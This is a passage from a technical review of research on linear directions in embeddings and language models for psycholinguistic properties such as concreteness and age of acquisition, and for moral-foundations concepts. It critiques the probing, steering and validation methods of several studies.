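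| Method | Cosine with first direction, English | Correlation with ratings, English | Cosine with first direction, German | Correlation with ratings, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.80 |
| First principal component | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Regression that limits the effect of outliers | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

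Three of the methods found nearly the same direction. Ordinary regression found one about 52 degrees away in English, and it fits the ratings best. This is less strange than it looks. If $c$ lists the covariance of each vector entry with the ratings, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, ordinary regression gives

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}c$$

whereas a difference between group means points roughly along $c$ itself. The two would agree if word vectors varied equally in all directions, but they don't. A high correlation therefore shows that a direction orders words by concreteness, but not that it is the only one that does. Wartena also tested the directions on the nouns used to build them. With 300 weights and more than 18,000 nouns, this should have inflated the English correlations only slightly.

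The vectors for concrete and abstract nouns pointed in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.945. The method partly guarantees this result, which Wartena considers perhaps the most remarkable, because both vectors are differences from the mean of all nouns and the two groups contain 66% of those nouns. Two random groups of these sizes would give a cosine of about −0.49. The remaining difference shows that moderately concrete nouns lie close to the line between the extremes. For sentiment, Lyngbaek and colleagues instead found a banana-shaped cloud, with neutral sentences away from that line.

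Adding the direction to word vectors didn't work as hoped. Subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*, and Wartena tried something similar with ambiguous words. *Parlament* is German for both an institution and its building. Moving its vector towards the concrete end should bring it closer to *Parlamentsgebäude*, the word for the building, but the cosine similarity rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. The average gain was 0.03 over ten German words and less than 0.01 over ten English words. *Replacement* moved away from *successor*. Moving the English words towards the abstract end made them slightly less similar to their abstract synonyms on average.

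The result is compatible with the model having a concreteness direction. Projections onto it match the ratings, and moving a word's vector along it raises the word's projection by definition. The experiment shows that a building and an institution differ in many ways besides concreteness, so changing that one property doesn't turn one sense into the other.

### A concreteness axis in four language models

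In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. They gave the models Wikipedia sentences, asked how concrete a noun was in each one, and recorded the activations at the last token of the question. At every layer, they subtracted the mean activation for 2,116 sentences with nouns rated 2 or lower from the mean activation for 2,256 sentences with nouns rated 4 or higher. They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best summarised these differences across layers.

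They tested it on 500 pairs of sentences written by GPT-5.1 and checked by two people. Each pair used the same noun literally and figuratively, as in a broken window and a window into a company's plans. From the middle layers on, a literal use scored higher than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word frequency can't explain this, because both sentences in a pair contain the same noun. Topic might explain it, because all four figurative examples in the paper are about business or pay, while the literal ones are about things like a storm-damaged roof and a rusty chain.

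A second test makes topic a less likely explanation. Ghosh and Jiang applied the Llama axis to six collections of text that people had annotated for figurative language, this time using the activations at the noun. For idioms and metaphors, the same measure was between 93% and 96%, two to four points below a classifier trained on each collection. For metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it (*the church joined the movement*), the results were 86% and 60%. They expected lower scores here because metonymy changes a word's concreteness less. But the 60% is hard to interpret because even the trained classifier scored only 63% on that collection.

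Ghosh and Jiang also conclude that the models compress concreteness into a single direction, because results got worse when they added a second, third and fourth. But they averaged the projections onto all the directions, and this method gives each direction an arbitrary sign. An informative second direction with the wrong sign would also have lowered the score. The experiment shows that one direction is enough for the task, but the others may also carry information about concreteness.

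Another result looks too good. When the prompt contained only the noun and the question, a small neural network trained on the activations predicted the Brysbaert ratings with a correlation of 0.98 in all four models. If the ratings of a typical noun have a standard deviation of 1.1 (an assumed figure) and come from 25 people, the noise ceiling is also about 0.98, so the network would have to predict the ratings as well as the noise allows. Repeated nouns are a more likely explanation. The 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns, and without the sentence, every prompt for the same noun is identical. Unless the split between training and test data kept all copies of a noun together, the network had been trained on many of the test prompts and their ratings. Ghosh and Jiang also chose the wording that gave the highest correlation. When the noun came earlier in the prompt, the correlation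 was around 0.80.

They then steered the models along the axis while the models rewrote sentences. Two people judged 100 rewrites in each condition. When steered towards the concrete end, the models made 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences literal, compared with 39 to 52 without steering. When steered towards the abstract end, the models made only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering.

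The axis clearly affects the output, but the judges rated figurativeness rather than concreteness. In one steered sentence, a heavy door "battled" someone's attempts to push it open, which is figurative but leaves the door as concrete as before. In another, a factory that closed in 1972 became one that "closed its door", which if anything adds a concrete object. An axis for figurative language would explain these examples better than one for concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that their axis may include correlated properties. Asking people to rate the concreteness of individual words in the steered and unsteered texts would help settle this.

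### Where in the model does a property sit?

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared layers on a much larger scale, with 58 properties and ten models. Five were encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, and five were decoders such as Gemma 3 27B, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. At each layer, the researchers measured a ridge probe's success by $R^2$, the share of the variance that it predicts in words it wasn't fitted to, and calculated selectivity as

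$$R^2_{\text{sel}}=R^2_{\text{obs}}-R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

where the first term comes from the true values and the second from the shuffled ones.

Presenting words in context rather than alone raised median selectivity by 0.112. It also changed where in the network the properties seemed to be. For words alone, selectivity peaked sharply, mostly in later layers. For words in context, it varied much less across layers, and large parts of the network reached 80% to 90% of the best layer's selectivity.

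A claim that concreteness "is in layer 20" may therefore describe the way someone extracted the vectors more than the model. The choice of summary matters as well. Besides the best layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff report a centre of mass,

$$\text{COM}=\frac{\sum_\ell \frac{\ell}{L}\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is how far the selectivity of layer $\ell$ exceeds that of the worst layer. Suppose a model has four layers with selectivities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35 (invented numbers). The best layer is the second, halfway through the model, but the centre of mass is at 0.66, about two-thirds of the way through.

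The order in which the properties peak varies less across models than the exact positions of the peaks. Frequency peaks early, while concreteness and valence peak later. When word representations were averaged over web sentences, the Spearman correlation between the orders was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. Researchers often use this layer by default, so they may find a poor match even if an earlier layer represents the property. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that final layers are specialised for predicting tokens, which may make other information harder for a linear probe to recover.

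The finding is more secure for decoders than for encoders, because selectivity has a weakness. A probe fitted to shuffled values can do worse than guessing the average, which makes its $R^2$ negative (it went as low as −0.58), and subtracting a negative number raises the selectivity. For example, if one layer has an $R^2$ of 0.60 on the true ratings and −0.05 on the shuffled ones (again invented), its selectivity is 0.65. Another layer with 0.58 and −0.20 predicts the true ratings less well but has a higher selectivity, 0.78, only because its probe overfits the shuffled values more.

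This seems to affect encoders in particular. Their best layer was in the last fifth of layers in 7% of cases when chosen by selectivity, but in 30% when chosen by plain $R^2$. For decoders, the figure was below 1% on both measures. Comparisons of layers should report both.

Tikhomirova and Wulff show individual properties only as heat maps of how far each layer falls below the best one, so they give no number for how well the probes recovered concreteness or age of acquisition. Their "age of acquisition" category contains only the tested ages from Dale and O'Rourke. They put adults' estimates of age of acquisition, from the Kuperman norms, under "familiarity". They didn't include imageability.

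In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge regression probes for concreteness and imageability, using about 2,100 words for each. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both text and images. Without an image, the probes' scores for both properties rose through the layers and levelled off near the end. Tikhomirova and Wulff found a drop in the final layers, but they took their vectors from a different place. Jiang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a prompt that asked the model to rate the word, so the later layers may have contained the rating it was about to give. When the prompt included a photograph related to the word, the probes did worse on the same words.

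The best extraction method also differs between models. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tests how well models represent the attributes of objects. For Gemma, using only the last token of a word gave much better results, while for the encoder DeBERTa the study used the average of all the word's tokens. Averaging over several layers worked best for both models. Using the same method for every model can therefore make one of them look worse than it is.

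### Which properties does text capture worst?

Hussain and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to 26 sets of word vectors. Ten came from text, ten from human behaviour, such as the first words people think of when they see another word, and six from brain or eye-tracking recordings. The text vectors were nearly all static embeddings, so the results don't apply directly to the inner layers of language models. The median $R^2$ across all the norms was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for brain data. The brain recordings covered few words and were noisy, so the last figure is weak evidence about what brains represent.

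Text and the other sources were worst at capturing how quickly and accurately people recognise a spoken word, read a word aloud, or decide whether a word is concrete or abstract. Hussain and colleagues suggest that these measures of performance may be less reliable or may depend on things other than meaning. Another possible reason, for the last task, is that people are slowest for words near the boundary between concrete and abstract. A linear probe couldn't fit that pattern with a concreteness direction, however good the direction was.

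The best behavioural vectors outperformed text-based vectors most on dominance, by 0.15 in $R^2$. They also did better by 0.07 to 0.09 on arousal, valence, bodily action and goals. These differences are probably underestimates, because the behavioural vectors came from far less data.

Text vectors had their largest lead over behavioural vectors, 0.27, on age of acquisition and part of speech. But the text vectors covered more words, so their probes had more training data. In a fairer comparison, Hussain and colleagues used the same words throughout and started with one set of text vectors, then added either a second text set or a behavioural set. Adding text worked better for age of acquisition, familiarity and frequency, but only by about 0.04. The researchers class all three as related to frequency, which hints that a probe for age of acquisition might be detecting frequency.

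### Does concreteness drive the agreement between people and models?

People and models might both order words by concreteness when asked to, even if concreteness plays little role otherwise. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, therefore used a task that never mentions concreteness. They showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was least similar to the other two. The 40 nouns used form 9,880 triplets, and each participant judged 247. The choices give a distance between the two nouns in each of the 780 possible pairs.

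Iaia and colleagues correlated these distances with the distances between the nouns' vectors in five German models. They did the same with differences in concreteness, which the participants rated afterwards. The correlations in the last column control for word frequency, length and similarity in spelling to other words.

| Model | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement with concreteness, after controls |
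|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

People's choices agreed with concreteness at 0.53 after the same controls. The figures for BERT and GPT-2 may be low because Iaia and colleagues took the vectors from the embedding matrix, before any later layer had processed them.

They then removed concreteness from the vectors. With $c_w$ as the concreteness of word $w$, they used ridge regression to estimate how the average vector changes with concreteness and kept only what was left over:

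$$x'_w=x_w-\hat a-\hat b\,c_w$$

Here $\hat b$ is a kind of concreteness direction. Removing it reduced agreement with people's choices by 20.6% on average. Removing frequency, length or spelling similarity reduced agreement by less than 7.6%.

Concreteness is thus the most important of these properties, though about four-fifths of the agreement remains without it. Concreteness would probably account for a smaller share in ordinary vocabulary. Iaia and colleagues took all the nouns from the group of related words in which concreteness varied most, then picked very concrete and very abstract ones that were similar in frequency, length and spelling. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of concreteness, but it makes concreteness a more useful guide to which word is the odd one out. If the significance tests treat the 780 pairs as independent, they also overstate the strength of the evidence,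 because each noun appears in 39 pairs.

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* looks for groups of similar vectors instead of directions. The study divided the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa, an encoder, into 200 clusters and checked whether the ratings within each cluster were distributed differently from those in the whole vocabulary. If the share of all rated words in rating band $j$ is $q_j$, the probability that $m$ randomly chosen words have counts $C_1,\dots,C_k$ in the $k$ bands is

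$$P(C)=\frac{m!}{C_1!\cdots C_k!}\prod_{j=1}^{k}q_j^{\,C_j}$$

A cluster counted as sensitive if its probability was below nearly all of the probabilities for 100,000 random sets of the same size. By this test, 60 clusters were sensitive to concreteness, 36 to age of acquisition and 27 to valence. These counts aren't quite comparable, because more tokens had concreteness ratings and a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect.

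The paper warns that clusters may reflect a correlated property, which for concreteness could well be part of speech. Some clusters contain only adjectives or only adverbs. Ghosh and Jiang report that nouns average 3.52 in the Brysbaert norms, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49, so a cluster of adjectives would seem sensitive to concreteness even if it had formed entirely by grammar. These averages, with the standard deviations and the number of words of each type, imply that part of speech explains 18% of the variance in concreteness. A direction that only separated the three types of word would correlate with the ratings at about 0.43. Testing within nouns, as Wartena did, rules out this explanation.

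### Age of acquisition or word frequency?

Children tend to learn common words first, so a direction that represents only frequency will roughly order words by age of acquisition. Language models can easily represent frequency, because it strongly affects how they learn. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) found that, by most of its measures, models learned frequent words earlier than rare words of the same type.

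A partial correlation tests whether a match goes beyond frequency. It is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing what a third one can predict in each. For projections $p$, ages of acquisition $y$ and log frequencies $f$,

$$r_{py\cdot f}=\frac{r_{py}-r_{pf}\,r_{yf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pf}^2)(1-r_{yf}^2)}}$$

*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) provides a realistic value for $r_{yf}$. For Spanish nouns, frequency and length together explain 37.5% of the variance in age of acquisition. If frequency alone explained that much, $r_{yf}$ would be −0.61, with a negative sign because common words are learned early. The table compares two invented directions that match the ages equally well.

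| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with age of acquisition | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with log frequency | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Partial correlation with age of acquisition | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Telling these directions apart requires the frequency data. Direction A is almost entirely a frequency direction, and its correlation of 0.55 with age of acquisition is close to the 0.49 it would have if frequency were its only information about age. Direction B contains information about age that frequency doesn't provide. To control for several variables at once, such as frequency, length and concreteness, researchers can predict both the projections and the ages from all of them, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors.

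Even a partial correlation of 0.42 isn't conclusive, because word counts are an imperfect measure of frequency. Film subtitles, for example, don't have the same word frequencies as a model's training text. Suppose a direction represents true frequency exactly, and the available counts measure it with a reliability of 0.8. If the counts correlate with age at −0.61, true frequency correlates with it at −0.61/√0.8 = −0.68. The direction then correlates with age at 0.68 and with the counts at −0.89, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.38, so a direction that represents only frequency would appear to pass the test.

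The best control is therefore the frequency of each word in the model's own training data, which researchers can count for fully open models. Otherwise, they can combine several counts. The norms that Tikhomirova and Wulff used include ten frequency measures, from blogs, newspapers, subtitles and other sources. One compares how common a word is in texts for younger and older pupils, which would be especially useful because a direction might pass a test against adult frequency just by separating children's texts from adults'.

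Controlling for frequency can also remove too much. Children learn many words early because they hear them often, so some of the variance that frequency shares with age of acquisition reflects a real cause of when words are learned. A direction could order words well by age of acquisition even if its partial correlation were zero, but that result would give no reason to call it an age-of-acquisition direction rather than a frequency direction.

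No study so far seems to have isolated an age-of-acquisition direction in a language model and shown that it encodes more than word frequency. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate age of acquisition from frequency and familiarity. The 36 sensitive clusters in RoBERTa have the same problem, and the paper that reports them says this result alone wouldn't show that the embeddings contain information about meaning.

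The closest test used models' predictions rather than directions. *From Exposure to Expectation* measured how improbable each noun was under three language models, both in a fixed sentence and in adults' speech to children. After controlling for frequency and length, five of the six measures had correlations with age of acquisition between −0.03 and 0.09. The sixth correlation was 0.14, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. A direction could still contain information that these predictions don't reveal, but the results don't support assuming that a good match between a direction and age-of-acquisition ratings reflects more than frequency.

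### Telling imageability from concreteness

Imageability has a similar problem, but the confound is concreteness rather than frequency. Jiang and colleagues recovered both properties with probes but didn't try to separate them, because their study didn't depend on the distinction. *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space* (2025) also estimates imageability from text embeddings and notes that imageability and concreteness ratings are correlated. Imageability estimates in either study could therefore succeed largely by tracking concreteness.

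Concreteness and imageability correlated at 0.93 among the 40 nouns that Iaia and colleagues used. Removing imageability from the vectors significantly changed the agreement with people's choices in every model except word2vec, but removing concreteness had a larger effect. With so few words and such similar ratings, the difference is weak evidence that concreteness rather than imageability is responsible.

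The same formula applies here. In the Glasgow Norms, concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91. Suppose that a direction correlates with imageability at 0.70 and with concreteness at 0.68 (invented numbers). Its partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.70-0.68\times0.91}{\sqrt{(1-0.68^2)(1-0.91^2)}}\approx 0.27$$

with imageability after controlling for concreteness, and 0.15 the other way round. The direction seems to contain a little of both. If its correlation with imageability were 0.62 instead, the first figure would be almost exactly zero. A drop of 0.08 in the raw correlation would thus remove all the evidence for imageability, and many studies are too small to measure a correlation that precisely.

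The Glasgow Norms, with more than 5,000 items, are large enough, but noise is still a limit. If both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.95 (an assumed figure), the difference between them would have a reliability of (0.95 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) = 0.44. Even a direction that perfectly represented the true difference would correlate with the measured difference at only about 0.67.

It would be more efficient to collect new ratings for words on which the two properties clearly differ, such as *anger* and *pain*. An imageability direction, unlike a concreteness direction, should place such words above others of equal concreteness. The list would also need easily imagined abstract words unrelated to feelings, because otherwise a direction that represented emotion would also pass the test.

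## Can moral foundations data check moral directions?

Researchers can test a pleasantness direction against human ratings of tens of thousands of words. No comparable ratings exist for moral concepts such as loyalty or sanctity. Researchers instead have word lists, labelled texts and questionnaires, mostly based on Moral Foundations Theory. Two studies from 2026 used this material to study moral directions in language models. Both found several distinct directions, but neither study's comparison with human data is specific enough to confirm that the directions represent the moral concepts they are named after.

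According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by quick intuition, using a few inherited concerns called foundations. The standard five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Each has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. Some versions add a sixth, liberty versus oppression. Care and fairness are called "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

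### Four kinds of data

The oldest resource is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that experts considered typical of each foundation. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* gives its size as 156 words and 168 word stems. The second version has about 210 words per category, up from 32, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*. For example, *compassion* is a care virtue and *brutality* is a care vice. A word is either on a list or not, so the dictionary can't show whether a direction orders the words within a category correctly. There is also no agreement between raters to report. The lists work better as seed words. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* uses them this way, averaging the GloVe vectors of each foundation's words and measuring how similar Facebook posts are to the average. Words used as seeds for a direction can't also be used to test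 it.

The extended dictionary, known as eMFD, has five scores between 0 and 1 for each of 3,270 words. Its developers assigned each annotator one foundation at a time and asked them to highlight passages in news articles that reflected it. A word's score for a foundation is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{times the word fell inside a highlight for that foundation}}{\text{times annotators looking for that foundation saw the word}}$$

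If annotators looking for care saw *kill* 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care score would be 0.8. The final scores are based on 510 annotators and 991 articles.

These scores are the closest equivalent to a valence rating, and *Moral Association Graph* uses them to evaluate automatic moral judgements of single concepts. But nobody rated the words themselves, so an ordinary word that often appears in passages about violence will get a high care score. The scores for rarer words are also imprecise, because a word needed only ten appearances per foundation to be included. At that minimum, a score of 0.3 has a standard error of at least 0.14. When the developers scored news articles with both the eMFD and the second expert dictionary, the two scores for the same foundation had correlations between 0.16 (betrayal) and 0.62 (harm). The eMFD also has a positive–negative score for each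 word, but this comes from an automatic sentiment program, VADER, so it isn't a human valence rating.

The third kind of data is annotated text. The main examples are a collection of tweets and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which has 16,123 comments from 12 forums. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment.

The fourth kind consists of vignettes and questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are about 130 one-sentence scenarios in which someone breaks a rule, for instance by laughing at a student who forgets her lines. Respondents judged which foundation each scenario violates. The share who chose the intended foundation is a continuous measure, but it applies to whole scenarios, and there are few of them. In the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), people rate how far they agree with statements about morality. Their answers measure their own values,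 so the questionnaire provides no ratings of words or texts to correlate with projections.

| Data | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert dictionaries | which words belong to a foundation | in or out |
| eMFD | which passages reflect a foundation | score from 0 to 1 per word |
| Twitter and Reddit corpora | which foundations a text expresses | labels from three or more people |
| Vignettes | which foundation a scenario violates | share of respondents per scenario |
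| MFQ-2 | how far they agree with moral statements | score per person |

Only the eMFD has continuous scores for a large vocabulary, and those scores describe the contexts in which words appear. A direct equivalent of the valence norms would require people to rate each word for each foundation.

### How well annotators agree

The *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* reports how well its annotators agreed. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. At least three annotators marked which of ten virtues and vices each tweet expressed, or labelled it nonmoral. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the seven topics, measured by kappa and an adjusted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The adjusted version corrects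 for categories being rare.

| Category | Kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Harm | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Fairness | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Cheating | 0.16 to 0.49 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 to 0.36 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Authority | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Subversion | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
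| Purity | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Degradation | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0.52 to 0.94 |

Hoover and colleagues consider the adjusted figures reasonably high. For testing a direction, though, the unadjusted ones are more relevant. If $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share expected by chance, the two measures are

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad \kappa_{\text{adj}}=2P_o-1$$

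For purity in the Hurricane Sandy tweets, kappa is 0.16 and the adjusted figure is 0.91. Solving the two equations shows that the annotators agreed on 95.5% of judgements ($P_o$) and would have agreed on 94.6% by chance ($P_e$). Chance agreement is this high because hardly any tweets are about purity, so the annotators mostly agreed that it was absent. A test of a purity direction therefore depends on the few tweets where at least one annotator thought purity was present.

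If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single annotator, even a perfect purity direction could reach a correlation of only 0.50 to 0.73 with the average of three annotators, depending on the topic. This maximum is much lower than the one for valence.

The annotators were 13 undergraduates at one Californian university. Ten called themselves liberal to some degree and two conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5, they endorsed care at 3.67 on average and purity at only 1.46. More conservative or religious annotators might have labelled different tweets as expressing purity. Hoover and colleagues asked the annotators to be consistent but deliberately didn't push for maximum agreement, because they considered moral judgements subjective and thought training could hide real differences. This is a good reason to keep each annotator's labels, but it doesn't help someone who needs one label per tweet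 to test a direction.

The way the tweets were selected also makes them a less independent test of seed-word directions. Moral tweets are rare, so Hoover and colleagues used word embeddings to find them. For each virtue and vice, they took the 500 tweets most similar to a set of seed words, then added 500 tweets with similarity scores near zero. A seed-word direction would therefore be tested on many texts that a similar method had already picked out. Moral language that uses none of the expected vocabulary is probably underrepresented, which makes the test easier.

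### Directions from moral vignettes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others were versions of them further trained to follow instructions.

Yu and colleagues derived the directions from the vignettes and from more scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote in the same style. The combined set of 1,325 scenarios covers the five foundations and a control category of harmless breaches of social convention. At each layer, the main direction for a foundation is the difference between the mean activation for its scenarios and the mean activation for the control scenarios.

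Experts reviewed the generated scenarios, and 39 people, mostly doctoral students, compared some of them with originals. The originals averaged 3.45 out of 5 for moral wrongness and the generated ones 3.31, close enough to count as equivalent in the study's statistical test. But participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, not which foundation it violated. A generated "loyalty" scenario that was actually about harm could have passed this survey, so the foundation labels depend on the experts' review.

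To test the directions, Yu and colleagues projected comments from the Reddit corpus onto them, using only comments with a single foundation label and high confidence. They say the full corpus has 61,200 posts, but it has only 16,123 comments, so they probably counted each annotator's label separately. If so, some labels in the test may reflect just one person's opinion.

They measured how far apart the projections of comments with a given foundation label and those of non-moral comments lie:

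$$\widetilde W_1=\frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance that one group's projections would have to move to match the other group's distribution, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. If the two distributions have the same shape, the result is the difference between their means in standard deviations.

Across the seven base models and five foundations, the distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the two groups were the same size and their scores had the same distribution shape, these distances would correspond to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.33 between projection and label. Another measure is the chance that a randomly chosen moral comment scores higher than a non-moral one, where guessing gives 50%. The median across base models was 61% for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the worst. Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness axis reached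 about 90% on this measure.

Noisy labels lower these figures, so the directions may be better than they look. The Reddit labels also combine virtues and vices. A comment that praises kindness is labeled as care, but a direction built from scenarios about cruelty may give it a low score.

The choice of layer inflates the figures. For each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest separation, considering only layers where the moral comments scored higher. The human labels therefore helped choose the layer, and the reported result could not be in the wrong direction. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 33% of layers ranked the two groups the wrong way round. Instruction training reduced this to 4%.

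### Are the foundations really separate?

A direction that separates care comments from non-moral ones may not represent care specifically, since a direction for anger or moral condemnation might separate them too. Yu and colleagues therefore also built directions that contrast one foundation with another, and measured how well each separated comments labeled with one foundation from comments labeled with the other.

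Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was the most distinct foundation in 12 models. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, sanctity's distance from authority was 0.82, while loyalty's was 0.07. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions, and that this supports the theory's pluralism. Their results better fit the weaker claim that models distinguish care and sanctity from the rest, while fairness, loyalty and authority overlap considerably. The overlap may come from the labels, because if annotators confused loyalty with authority, even perfect directions would separate the labels badly.

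Yu and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios for different foundations differ in sentiment. On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, the averages ranged from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, with social conventions at +0.01. They think their directions are unlikely to reflect a single negative-valence direction, because the scenarios for the foundations weren't uniformly more negative than those for the conventions.

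But VADER scores the words in a sentence and often misses what happens in it. The loyalty scenarios describe disloyal behaviour, yet they have the most positive average score, perhaps because they mention things like teams and friends. A language model can recognise that betraying a friend is bad even if *friend* is a pleasant word. Human ratings of how unpleasant each scenario is would be a better check. Projecting the scenarios onto a well-tested valence direction would also help.

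The search for finer-grained features gave some support to the foundation names, but some features fit their labels poorly. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for four models and selected the ten features closest to each foundation's direction at each layer they examined. GPT-5.1 then described the web texts that activated each feature most, and five experts in the theory checked the descriptions. Some care features respond to accounts of physical suffering, which fits the care foundation well. But one "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistants, as in *assistant professor*, and a "fairness" feature responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence. Neither has much to do with moral concern. The search found no clear loyalty features.

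Finally, they steered the models and measured how the models' answers to MFQ-2 changed. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose steadily with steering strength. This shows that the directions affect the answers, but the main analysis covers only the steered foundation, so a direction that made a model agree more with every statement would produce the same result.

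A second experiment partly addresses this. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care and measured the effect on a questionnaire about general values, after removing any overall tendency to agree. Of 84 changes, 76% went in the direction that earlier psychological research predicted. The changes aren't independent, because two of the six outcomes are summaries that include the other four. On a single question about political views, only 4 of 14 models moved as predicted.

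### Six probes trained on generated sentences

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how moral directions relate to each other. The study used three base models from the OLMo family, the main one with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained one linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs.

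All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but with 16 test sentences, the true accuracy could still be as low as 79%. The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The directions' cosine similarities would be close to 1 if the model only detected moral content in general, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The average was about 0.26, so the directions are mostly distinct but overlap somewhat.

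To test whether this was specific to morality, Reblitz-Richardson used the same method, with matched neutral sentences, to train probes for six other properties, including tense, topic, grammaticality and sentiment. The average similarity of these probes was 0.013, so the training method alone doesn't explain what the moral directions have in common.

The moral directions could still be similar because they all track emotion. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and desecration are all upsetting, unlike their neutral counterparts. Only one of the six directions in the comparison set came from a sentiment probe, so we can't tell from that set how similar directions for several emotional categories would be to each other. Reblitz-Richardson calls the role of emotion the main open question and suggests training probes on emotional but non-moral sentences. A quicker first check would be to measure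 how similar each moral direction is to the existing sentiment direction.

The foundations didn't group as the theory predicts. At layer 7, the average similarity was 0.265 within the individualizing and binding groups and 0.260 between them. A permutation test found no evidence for the two groups at any layer, but it couldn't have found any, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

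Loyalty and authority had the most similar directions at layer 7, which fits the results of Yu and colleagues. But sanctity fell into the same cluster as care in 10 of 16 layers of Reblitz-Richardson's model, whereas Yu and colleagues found it to be the most distinct foundation. The disagreement may come from differences in the models, the texts or the measures, since one study compares the directions themselves and the other compares how they separate human-labelled comments.

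### Training labels or outside evidence?

In Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment, the same labels defined both the training and the test sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these sentences, starting from handwritten examples, and automatic filters and another model's judgements helped to select them. High accuracy therefore shows that OLMo's activations contain whatever distinguishes Claude's moral sentences from its neutral ones, but not that people would sort the sentences into the same six foundations.

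Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the directions carry over to 300 moral dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. The moral text scored higher than its neutral counterpart in over 90% of pairs, but a general moral direction would produce the same result. The directions for the dilemmas also overlapped more with their own two foundations, which accounted for 11.8% of a dilemma direction on average, compared with 4.4% for unrelated pairs. This suggests that the foundation directions contain more than general moral content. Since Claude also wrote the dilemmas, the match may partly reflect how Claude depicts each foundation.

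The only outside evidence comes from 30 original vignettes, five per foundation, chosen because respondents agreed on them most. Reblitz-Richardson used these to build a second set of directions in the 7-billion-parameter model and compared them with the directions from the generated sentences. The similarities ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty (angles of 86 to 78 degrees). All six were positive and larger than one would expect from random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

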